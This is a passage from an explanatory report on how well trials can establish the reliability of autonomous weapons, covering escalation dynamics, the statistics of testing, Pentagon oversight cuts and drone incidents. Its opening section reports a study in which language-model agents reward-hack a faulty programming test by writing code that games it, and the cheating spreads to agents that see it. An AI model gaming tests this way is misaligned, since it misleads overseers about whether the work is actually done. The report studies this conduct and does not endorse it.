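In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured how behaviour spreads in groups of software agents. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents, which ran mainly on six commercial language models. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognises the test and returns the answer needed to pass. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway, or stop and report the faulty test.

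When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier code. Of those that saw a cheat the system had marked as accepted, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels showing whether the system had accepted it. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the round after it first cheated to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the others cheated 2% of the time. The team experiments are better evidence that seeing a cheat causes cheating, because Vaid could control what each agent saw in them, whereas in the networks that depended on what the neighbours had done.

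Catching the cheats did not reliably stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record also cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked better when they came early, holding cheating in the networks to 12%. The choice of model also mattered a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

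These percentages don't apply to weapons, because all of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one bad test. Drones don't write code or read their teammates' files, and most of those with learned components use recognisers rather than language models. But the finding that a model can behave quite differently in a group than alone, even with the same connection strengths, probably carries over to drones. An army that tested drones one at a time would miss such a change.

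Weapons could also copy each other's mistakes without any language model. If one drone wrongly reports a lorry as a confirmed target, and the other drones' software gives confirmed reports more weight than its own camera images, that one error could send the whole group to the lorry. Vaid's audit result suggests testing whether withdrawing a false report stops the drones that have already received it.

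### Weapons that react to an enemy's weapons

An army can test the drones in its own swarm together, but it cannot test them against an opponent's software, because the opponent keeps that software secret.

Fighting between two autonomous systems can escalate even if one side's engineers correctly describe their system as restrained. Suppose side A's system always answers an attack with 0.9 times the force it has just received, and side B's with 1.3 times (the numbers are invented). Each full exchange multiplies the force by 0.9 × 1.3, or 1.17, so after 15 exchanges it is more than ten times what it was at the start. If B's multiplier were 1.1, the product would be 0.99 and the fighting would slowly die down. Neither army can work out the product beforehand, because each knows only its own multiplier.

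The weapons' speed determines how long people have to intervene, though it doesn't affect the product. Fifteen exchanges take about two weeks at one a day, but 15 minutes at one a minute. CNAS (2021), the think tank that published Scharre's study, warned that if combat outpaces human control, leaders might be unable to manage escalation and might find it much harder to end a war.

Scharre's analogy is the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. American share indices, already down more than 4% that day, fell a further 5% to 6% within minutes and then rebounded almost as quickly, according to the official summary of the two US market regulators' report (CFTC and SEC, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*), reprinted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). Mother Jones (2010) quotes the regulators' account of how the crash began. At 2:32 p.m. an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000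 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

Under this rule, the program's own sales could lead it to sell more. If the market traded 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. If high-speed trading programs then passed the same contracts back and forth until the volume reached 50,000, the selling program would sell 4,500, even as the price fell. Scharre says a sale that would normally have taken several hours took 20 minutes. The selling program followed its rule and did not malfunction.

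Analysts still dispute how much of the crash this one sale explains. It made up only 1.3% of the day's trading in that contract, and in 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London trader with manipulating the market. Scharre concludes that automated trading at least made the crash worse.

The comparison with the stock market crash understates the danger of war in some ways. Stock exchanges have "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices drop too fast, and these tripped more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. Two armies have no shared authority that can halt the fighting, and the sinking of a ship can't be reversed in minutes as the fall in share prices was. The comparison overstates the danger in other ways, because trading programs can act many times a second for as long as the market is open, while a drone has to fly to its target and eventually runs out of ammunition.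 The crash shows that competing automated systems can drive each other into a spiral nobody planned, but it doesn't show how often weapons would do so.

### What wargames have found

In a wargame, people play out an imaginary conflict and make decisions as it develops. Yuna Wong and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, used one to study autonomous weapons and published the results in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The game was set in a future in which the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against a China that dominated its region. All sides had autonomous systems, and players could change how much autonomy those systems had. They used these settings to signal resolve.

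In a wargame described in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Wong said the team had speculated that robots might destroy only each other, without anybody caring or even noticing. Instead, the conflict grew until people died, which Wong said "really raised the temperature".

RAND calls the work exploratory, and it is weak evidence about how likely such escalation is. The findings come from a wargame that had no matching version with slower weapons, so the effect of speed can't be separated from the effects of the scenario and the players. People's assumptions determined how the imaginary weapons reacted. The designers had also set out to ask whether machine-speed decisions could lead to machine-speed escalation. *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons*, a page on a campaign website, quotes the RAND finding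 without mentioning these limits.

Laird, a co-author of the RAND report, gives reasons to take the possibility seriously anyway. A government that fears a sudden attack by autonomous weapons may feel pressure to strike first. A government may also deliberately reduce its attacks to calm a conflict, but weapons programmed to exploit every opening could respond to the lull by attacking. Human commanders misread such signals too, but they can consider whether a pause is meant as an offer to de-escalate.

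CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a better-controlled experiment, which found no such danger. In 2023 the think tank asked 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security to respond to a crisis between two fictional nuclear powers. It randomly assigned them to two groups, which differed only in what they knew about the rival's AI capabilities. The groups' responses showed no statistically significant difference. But with 29 players, the experiment could have missed even a fairly large difference, and it didn't vary the speed of any weapon. It therefore doesn't contradict RAND's result, although CSIS is right that most claims about AI and escalation rest on scenarios and illustrative games.

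When AI models play a wargame themselves, the outcome seems to depend heavily on their instructions. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes a simulated border crisis between two nuclear-armed states. The AI players avoided escalation in two of three versions, but not in the third, where the organisers had told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

A clash between drones would also have to escalate a great deal to become a nuclear war. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that AI's effect on stability between nuclear powers will depend fundamentally on their second-strike capabilities, their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government that is sure of this ability has less reason to act in haste. This offers some reassurance about nuclear war, but much less about a naval skirmish that neither side wanted.

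An army can reduce the risk without its opponent's agreement. Participants in another wargame, run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft even if China refuses or cheats, as Breaking Defense reported. In the example of the two systems, A could stop the growth by lowering its number from 0.9 to 0.75, if B's stayed at 1.3. But A would then answer every attack with a quarter less force than it had received, and in a real war that might make it lose.

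## How much can testing prove before a weapon is used?

The examples so far assumed their failure rates. In practice, an army has to estimate them from trials, preferably before it first uses the weapon. How much it learns depends on how many trials it can afford and how closely they match the conditions of the war.

### The rule of three

Suppose a weapon has the same probability of failure, p, on every flight, and one flight has no influence on the next. The chance of n flights without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would give a clean record less than a 5% chance. The largest value they can't rule out solves

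(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n trials without a failure, an army can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The table uses the exact formula and assumes 20 test flights a day.

| Clean flights | Failure rate is below | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | Under a day |
| 30 | 10% | A day and a half |
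| 300 | 1% | 15 days |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5 months |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 41 years |

If each trial uses up the weapon, 3,000 trials would cost $1.5 million with $500 drones but $3 billion with $1 million missiles. Armies can therefore test cheap drones much more thoroughly than they have ever tested missiles.

These numbers apply only if no test flight fails. A single failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so the army needs about 4,700 flights to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. A good weapon can also fail the test through bad luck. One that fails on average once in 10,000 flights, ten times better than required, still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 flights.

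Short tests can only weed out weapons that hardly work. In the Ukrainian ministry's trial, a drone passed if it hit at least two times in three attempts. A drone that hits half the time would pass half the time, and one that hits only 30% of the time would pass more than 20% of the time. Drones with hit rates of 80% and 95% would pass 90% and 99% of the time, so the trial barely distinguishes them.

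The same arithmetic applies to weapons that search an area. In Jacques's model, if a munition makes α false attacks per square kilometre on average, its chance of searching A square kilometres without a false attack is e^(−αA), which falls to 5% when A is about 3/α. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.001 per square kilometre, an army would have to test the munition over about 3,000 square kilometres without a false attack. The test area would also need to have as many objects per square kilometre that the munition could mistake for targets as the place where the army expects to fight.

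### Rates too low to measure

Engineers want some systems, such as aircraft controls, to fail far less often than once in 100,000 flights. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Such software would fail on average once in ten billion hours, or more than 1.1 million years. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

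Testing can still take impractically long if testers repair each fault as it appears, plot the falling failure rate and extend the line. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, tried this method with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

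Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose that before the test, an officer considers every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n clean flights, the officer should put the chance of another m clean flights at

(n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

After 3,000 flights without a failure, the chance of another 3,000 without one is only about 50%. To justify a higher estimate, the officer needs some other reason to trust the weapon, such as knowledge of how its makers built it. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can scientifically justify "relatively modest".

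Rob Ashmore of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory is more optimistic. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), he argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He also thinks developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

His view is compatible with Butler and Finelli's calculations, which are much less discouraging for systems that make few decisions. They calculate that if a system handles one input a month, and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would reach even the one-in-a-billion level. By contrast, a recogniser that examines ten frames a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If its error rate were one in a million per frame and its errors were independent, it would have a 3.5% chance of making at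 least one error in that hour. Real errors are likely to cluster, because consecutive frames look alike.

Few weapons need to be as reliable as an airliner's controls, and armies already accept shells that don't explode and missiles that miss. With enough money, testers can run enough trials to measure failure rates such as 1 in 1,000, but deciding what those trials should include is harder.

### A million combinations

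Suppose testers list ten conditions that might affect a recogniser, such as light, weather, season, camera height and the amount of netting, and allow four settings for each. That gives 1,048,576 (4¹⁰) combinations. Flying once in each combination would take more than 140 years at 20 flights a day.

Testers can reduce this number with a structured test design, which assumes that most failures depend on only one or two conditions. The ten conditions contain 720 pairs of settings, such as dusk with rain or snow with netting. Each flight tests 45 of these pairs, so a well-chosen set of 64 flights can include every pair four times. With 256 flights, testers can include every group of three settings.

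This kind of testing is very good at finding large failures, such as a detector that finds nobody at dusk, but poor at measuring small ones. Four flights without a failure in dusk and rain show only that the failure rate in those conditions is below 53%. Even the 256 flights could miss a failure that occurs only when four particular settings are combined.

The test design also covers only the conditions that the testers thought of. A team that did not know that neural networks can recognise the ground in a radar image instead of the vehicle might not have included the background as a condition to test.

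### What the trials leave out

The rule of three assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the war. Suppose a weapon completes 3,000 clean trials, so that its failure rate in familiar conditions is below 1 in 1,000. In the war, 5% of its encounters are unlike anything in the trials, and 20% of those go wrong. The overall error rate is

0.95 × (rate in familiar conditions) + 0.05 × 0.20

The second part alone is 1%, ten times the rate the army thought it had established. Another million error-free trials of the same kind would reduce only the first part. To get the combined rate below 1 in 1,000, the army would have to keep unfamiliar encounters under 0.5% of all encounters or make the weapon much better at handling them.

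The 5% and the 20% are invented, and an army can't get the real figures from trials alone. It could estimate the 5% by comparing its test pictures with recordings from the front, if it has any. To estimate the 20%, it would need to know the right answers in situations it didn't foresee. An error rate of 20% isn't an unreasonably high guess, because the US Air Force's experimental program was right only about a quarter of the time after its sensor and task changed.

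Trials can also be less independent than they look. Suppose an army flies 100 drones a day for 30 days. It has 3,000 flights without a failure, but they cover only 30 days of weather. If all the drones fail on certain kinds of day, the relevant number of trials is 30, and the army can conclude only that such days make up less than about 10% of the total. If all the flights were in July, the army can't apply that estimate to the whole year.

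### What simulation adds

A simulator can run 300,000 flights without destroying a drone. Testers can stage a near-collision or fill a street with simulated civilians. They can also replay a failed flight with only the light changed, which is impossible outdoors because the wind and shadows will have changed too.

The rule of three gives testers a failure rate for the simulator, however many flights they simulate. The real rate may differ, because the simulator's designers had to decide what to include in it. The detector that improved on simulated dusk images found almost none of the people in real night photographs. The dogfighting program learned tactics that made sense only in a simulator where collisions were harmless.

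Testers can check a simulator by flying some of its scenes for real. If they fly 200 and the outcome differs in ten, the simulator is wrong about one flight in 20, so they can learn very little about real flights from a simulated failure rate of 1 in 100,000. To show that simulated and real outcomes differ less than once in 1,000 flights, they would need about 3,000 real flights that all match. They would need the same number to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 without a simulator.

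Cummings goes further and argues that simulation alone is never enough to successfully deploy an AI system that learns from data. That is hard to prove for every system, but the arithmetic supports her advice that countries should invest in physical test ranges. Simulation is most useful for finding failures that testers can then try to reproduce outdoors.

### Proofs and safety arguments

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program obeys a stated rule for every input in some range. For example, a drone's software might have to refuse to attack whenever its calculated position is outside a boundary. Engineers can write this rule exactly and prove that the code follows it at every position, which no number of test flights could show. But the proof doesn't show that the calculated position is correct, so if an enemy feeds the drone false navigation signals, the drone may attack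 a village outside the boundary without breaking the rule.

The first difficulty with an image recogniser is writing the rule it must meet. Nobody can define a tank exactly in terms of pixels, which is why developers train a network. They can, however, require that small changes to a picture do not change its label.

A toy network shows how such a proof works. It takes a picture of two pixels, with brightness a and b, and labels it "tank" if 3a − 2b is above zero. For a picture with a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, the result is 1.0. If each pixel can change by up to 0.1, the worst case is a = 0.5 and b = 0.5, which gives 0.5. The label stays "tank" for every change up to that size, including infinitely many pictures that nobody has tested. If each pixel can change by up to 0.3, the worst case is a = 0.3 and b = 0.7, which gives −0.5, so the label can change.

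Real networks have many layers and process many pixels, so engineers can usually prove only that a network's answer will stay the same when a picture they already have changes slightly. Snow on a tank changes the picture far more than that. If the network mistakes a particular hay baler for a tank, the same kind of proof may show that it will keep making that mistake when the picture changes slightly.

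An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It begins with a main claim, such as "this drone will not attack outside its assigned area", and divides it into smaller claims about navigation, software and crew training. Developers then attach evidence to each smaller claim. The boundary proof might support the one about software, and jamming trials might support the one about navigation. A reviewer who sees each claim beside its evidence can ask whether the jamming trials included false signals as well as lost ones.

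An assurance case does not create evidence, and its main claim is less certain than any single claim it depends on. If it depends on five independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 77%. The people who write the case may also start out convinced that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway.

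### When an update needs new tests

Butler and Finelli treat each repaired version of a program as a different program with its own failure rate. Strictly speaking, 3,000 failure-free flights with one version of a recogniser are evidence only about that version.

An army needs new tests after any change that could affect what the recogniser sees, how it labels it or what the weapon then does. Such changes include new connection strengths, a different camera, a lower score threshold or a new type of target. Even a heavier battery might matter if it makes the drone shake, because some detectors handle blur badly. An army also needs new tests when it moves an unchanged weapon to another region, because the old tests no longer represent the place where the weapon will be used.

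If developers retrain a recogniser every three weeks and testers can fly it 20 times a day, each version gets at most 420 test flights before the next one replaces it. Even if none of those flights fails, testers can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 0.7%, or 1 in 140. An army that updates this often cannot show a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 by testing each version from scratch.

Comparing versions on stored recordings can save much of this work. Suppose the old and new versions give the same answers in 30,000 recorded encounters. By the rule of three, they disagree in fewer than about 1 in 10,000 encounters of that kind, so the new version's failure rate in such encounters can exceed the old one's by no more than that. If the versions disagree in some encounters, testers can concentrate their flights on similar scenes. The comparison doesn't cover conditions missing from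 the recordings.

The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons calls for regression testing, which means repeating old tests after a software change to check that safety features still work. Testers also have to identify any new operating states and test those further. Identifying new states suits software written by hand, because its engineers can list states such as "searching" and "returning to base". A retrained network may have the same states as before and still label lorries differently.

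Repeated testing also makes a test less informative. Suppose every version of a recogniser fails 1% of the time. Each version has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure, but if the developer submits 20 versions, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. The army would then buy a version that passed by luck. Developers can also train a new version on the pictures that the last one got wrong, after which those pictures no longer test how it handles something new.

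Keeping some test data secret from the developer prevents this second problem. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* reports that White House budget office guidance recommends that US agencies do this when they evaluate AI independently. It also reports that agencies have struggled to test AI early and to keep evaluating it, because the systems vary so widely.

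### What self-driving cars showed on the road

Armies seldom publish their weapons' failures, so Cummings studied self-driving cars, which also use machine learning in situations where mistakes can kill. US regulators require companies to report crashes that happen while a car is driving itself on public roads. In her count of the 2023 crashes in California, the two largest groups were possible false detections (50%) and other people's unexpected actions (33%), and both emerged only on real roads.

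The 50% figure is less certain than the others. It is based on how often other vehicles hit the cars from behind, and Cummings notes that rear-end collisions make up only about 30% of human drivers' crashes. But a self-driving car could reach 50% just by avoiding other kinds of crash. If human drivers have 30 rear-end collisions and 70 other crashes, a self-driving car with 30 of each would reach 50% without braking wrongly any more often. Cummings says nobody knows what causes the false detections, although there is some evidence that shadows do.

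The Cruise accident is stronger evidence that a sensible test can miss a serious failure. The car made its more serious mistake after its emergency stop, when it moved off with the pedestrian underneath it. A track test that ended with the stop might have recorded a success.

Long experience on the road has not removed such surprises. Waymo, another self-driving company, later had to recall all its cars because they kept driving around stopped school buses, which is illegal in the United States. No one had been injured, but the cars had failed in a common situation with well-known rules.

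Crash rates look much more favourable. In a 2025 paper in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the company's cars, over 56.7 million driverless miles, with human drivers. The cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but the differences are large.

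Cummings rejects any claim that AI drives better than people, because every self-driving car company uses remote staff who interpret difficult scenes for the cars or take control. That is a good reason to credit the whole system instead of the software alone, but it doesn't change the number of crashes. The remote staff matter more in the comparison with weapons, because a drone that has lost its radio link can't get that help.

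Self-driving cars seem to crash less often than human drivers, but they still sometimes fail in ways their designers did not predict.

Even 56.7 million miles are too few to establish the cars' death rate. American drivers average a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so they would have roughly even odds of covering 56.7 million without one. By the rule of three, a company would need nearly 300 million miles without a death to show that its cars' rate is below one per 100 million.

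Waymo's cars drive the same few cities every day, and nobody there is systematically trying to fool them. No army will get that much peacetime practice in the places where it later fights. Cummings credits shared accident reports with solving the problems that came with automation in airliners in the 1990s, and complains that self-driving companies keep theirs to themselves. Armies have even stronger reasons to keep such reports secret.

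### Who checks the tests in the United States

The American armed services run their own operational tests, in which troops use a weapon under realistic conditions. An independent Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, has overseen these tests since 1983. Congress created the office after scandals over the M16 rifle and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, according to a letter from members of Congress published by Senator Warren's office (2026).

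On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office. In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he argued that some of the office's functions were redundant and made it harder to deploy the best systems quickly. He estimated that the cuts would save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

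Accounts of the office's original size differ. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported 82 civilian staff, while Breaking Defense reported 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, lists the civilian positions in each unit. Their total fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June 2025, then rose to 45 in January 2026.

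The number of weapon programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some of the programmes that left the list had ended or merged, but the office removed others because it decided they no longer needed oversight. Based on GAO's count of positions, the office had about three programmes per position before the staff cuts, nearly six just after them and just under four in January 2026.

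Staff who assess individual weapons told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. Breaking Defense mentions electronic warfare among the gaps in expertise. This gap matters for testing drones because manufacturers automate the last part of an attack mainly because of jamming.

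Oversight is especially limited for weapons that the Pentagon develops through a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition. According to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the oversight office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to monitor more of these programmes, but by February 2026 it covered 15 of roughly 110. Staff also worried that the services could use this route to avoid some tests.

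Outsiders can now see fewer of the test results. In their letter, members of Congress complain that the Pentagon had removed all the office's unclassified annual reports from its website by the end of July 2026. They add that the Pentagon had not yet addressed any of the 13 recommendations from an earlier audit, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), which found that policies for most weapons spending largely failed to bring in testers early. The members oppose the cuts, but they take most of their figures from GAO.

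The American military services still run weapons trials, but the cuts mainly affect the people who might notice that a trial was too easy. Checking for this is a large part of testing a learned component, because passing a trial means little until someone has asked what conditions it left out.

### Ten AI projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a separate October 2026 report on how the Pentagon manages AI, counts 378 uses of AI across the department as of February 2026. GAO also asked ten military services, commands and agencies about one project each, including automatic target recognition. That survey ran from June to August 2025, more than a year before the report appeared, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

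Six of the ten respondents had identified risks in using their project in operations, and four had not. Any system for use in war carries some risk, so the four that found none may not have looked hard enough, and the six projects with identified risks are not necessarily worse.

In a review directed by Alissa Czyz, four respondents said their projects' requirements did not match the Pentagon's six principles for responsible AI, which include verification and real-time monitoring. These principles come from a 2021 memo. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, Czyz said that the principles were not binding instructions and that some of the projects were at an early stage.

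Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post about the report, says an Air Force respondent complained that companies weren't transparent about the data, algorithms or characteristics of their proprietary models. A tester who doesn't know what pictures a recogniser was trained on can't easily work out which conditions its training didn't cover.

The division meant to help with such problems had filled three of its ten positions by February 2026, and officials doubted it would fill the rest during a reorganisation. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) adds that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April 2026. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to address the division's staffing problem and write a charter for the department's responsible-AI council, which did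 not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

Ten projects out of at least 378 are too few to show how common these problems are, and GAO did not test whether the systems worked. But seven respondents said someone would continuously monitor their system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know whether anyone would. If nobody monitors a weapon in use, its developers will not learn about failures their tests missed, and the army can't count its successful missions as further trials.

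## What have trials and combat shown so far?

Public evidence about how autonomous weapons behave in use is thin, and the best-documented failures are more than 20 years old. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The Patriot tracked objects by radar and classified them by written rules about how they moved. It had no learned components, so these accidents show problems an army can have even without machine learning.

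### The Patriot in 2003

On 23 March a British Tornado bomber was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both men on board the Tornado.

The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, found several causes. The rule for recognising such missiles was very broad because it covered the many models in use around the world instead of the few Iraq might own. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably lost power without warning in the cockpit. The battery's crew could not easily check with anyone else because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they had been trained to react fast and trust the system. According to the inquiry,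 if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Scharre's later book, *Army of None* (2018), the Patriot's screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because several radars were interfering with each other. An officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not mean them to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready, and the missiles homed in on White's aircraft.

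The Patriot failed as a semi-autonomous weapon and as a supervised autonomous weapon within days. It was semi-autonomous when it shot down the Tornado, since a person decided to fire. The battery that killed White was operating autonomously under supervisors who no longer knew what it would do next.

Unlike the records of later cases, the Patriot record also includes a count of how often things went right. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties and that Patriots had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Two of the 11 objects in those engagements, or 18%, were therefore friendly, but the Patriots shot down only about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. The board pointed out that with so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even a very unlikely fault could end in a shootdown. The recogniser that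 searches for five targets among 1,000 objects has the same problem.

Investigators could read the rule that the Tornado had matched, see that it was too broad and recommend a narrower one, whereas a trained network would have had no such rule to read.

### American trials in 2025

In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, Anduril's software for controlling uncrewed vehicles. According to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. They were a possible hazard to other vessels, and crews worked through the night until 9 a.m. to tow them ashore. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which summarises the same report, puts the number that idled at over a dozen. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely,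 but four sailors wrote in a follow-up report that unless the software configuration was immediately corrected and checked, there would be "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life".

When a dozen or more of 30 boats stop in one exercise, a shared cause is much more likely than a dozen separate breakdowns. Anduril later confirmed that the cause was a software fault, which it said it had fixed. None of the boats attacked anything, and idling is often a sensible response for a machine that can't follow its instructions.

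The Journal's report appeared in late November 2025, the same week as Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. Together, the two news organisations described several other failures of Anduril equipment, which had little in common.

| 2025 | What happened | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| January | A Ghost X, a small helicopter drone, spun out of control and crashed near soldiers in Germany | Mechanical: a rotor fault |
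| May | Over a dozen drone boats idled during a Navy exercise | Software |
| August | An interceptor drone crashed in Oregon and started a 22-acre fire | None given |
| August | The engine of an uncrewed fighter jet suffered damage before a planned test flight | Mechanical |
| November | Two Altius drones crashed in Air Force tests in Florida, one after a nosedive of 8,000 feet | None given |

A nail damaged the jet's engine, according to The Daily Wire's *Crashed Drones From Defense Startup Highlight American Ingenuity, Not Failure*. The interceptor that started the fire was an Anvil, a quadcopter that the U.S. Marine Corps describes as easily controlled through Lattice software. The software could have contributed to the fire, but so could a motor or a battery.

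None of these accounts attributes a failure to a learned component, and none describes a weapon picking the wrong target. They are evidence about reliability, mostly whether the machines stay in the air. A buyer can't tell from an Altius crash whether the weapon might attack the wrong vehicle.

Collections of AI failures can hide this difference. OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* (2025), an entry in an incident database with AI-generated explanations, treats the crashes as malfunctions of AI systems, whatever caused them. It also labels Yahoo Finance's copy of the Reuters story an "AI hazard" and U.S. News & World Report's copy, which has the same headline, an "AI incident". Anyone who counts entries in such a database to find out how often autonomous weapons fail will include some mechanical failures, such as rotor faults, and get a result that depends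 partly on the software's inconsistent labelling.

Boats that ran other companies' software had more dangerous accidents that summer. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), an extract from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, describes one off California in June. A support vessel was towing a drone boat out to sea when an operator on the dock accidentally sent a command that unlocked the boat's autonomous mode. The boat's software, made by L3Harris, was programmed to keep it at least 80 metres from every other object, but it was still roped to the support vessel. The drone boat sped off, swerved from side to side and capsized the support vessel, throwing the captain into the water.

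Scharre wrote in 2016 that autonomous systems "will do precisely what they are programmed to do", which makes them both reliable and maddening. The 80-metre rule is an example. It is short, readable and sensible on the open sea, but apparently nobody had considered how it would affect a boat under tow. The rule does not explain why the boat then turned round and advanced on the towing vessel at speed, and the reason remains unclear. Another captain steered between the two. Engineers later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently, which would also have helped the Patriot crew in April 2003.

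In July a boat stalled during another Navy test, and while officials tried to fix the software, a second boat rammed it, flew over its deck and landed on the other side. Reuters, which obtained videos, identified the builders as Saronic and BlackSea. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and another company's autonomy software.

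### "We do fail … a lot"

In a blog post answering the November reports, Anduril admitted that "we do fail … a lot" and argued that failures are an essential part of progress (Chomsky, *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*). The company says that more than 200 engineers run thousands of tests a year at six sites, and that reporters had picked out a handful. It gives the example of an Altius trial that it paused because a software problem made the launch tube recoil unsafely. Engineers fixed the fault, and the drone flew two days later. The Daily Wire, which strongly supports Anduril, adds that America's CORONA spy satellites failed 12 times before one returned any film.

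This is right as a defence of testing. If two companies make equally good drones and one tests ten times as often, that company will have about ten times as many crashes. A record with no failed tests would be more worrying, since it would suggest the tests were too easy.

It is less convincing as a defence of the products, because Anduril had described the Altius as battle-ready and had sent hundreds to Ukraine before the two crashes in November. "Thousands of tests" also doesn't give a failure rate without the number of failures. Reuters could not determine how many Altius test flights had failed. The company's spokesperson said the drone had flown more than 2,000 hours but gave no results for those flights.

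The numbers for the Ghost X are a little better. Anduril says that one American brigade flew it on nearly 400 sorties. If the rotor failure in Germany was the only serious failure in those sorties, the formula for one failure puts the rate below about 1.2% (4.7 ÷ 400). Anduril does not say that it was the only one, so the calculation can't be finished. The company also reports that the brigade was 300% more effective than units without the drone, but that is a claim about usefulness, and it may well be true even if the drone crashes fairly often.

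### Attacks without a radio link

Three reports describe drones that may have chosen their own targets in combat. Each incident matters less than it might seem until someone shows that software chose the targets.

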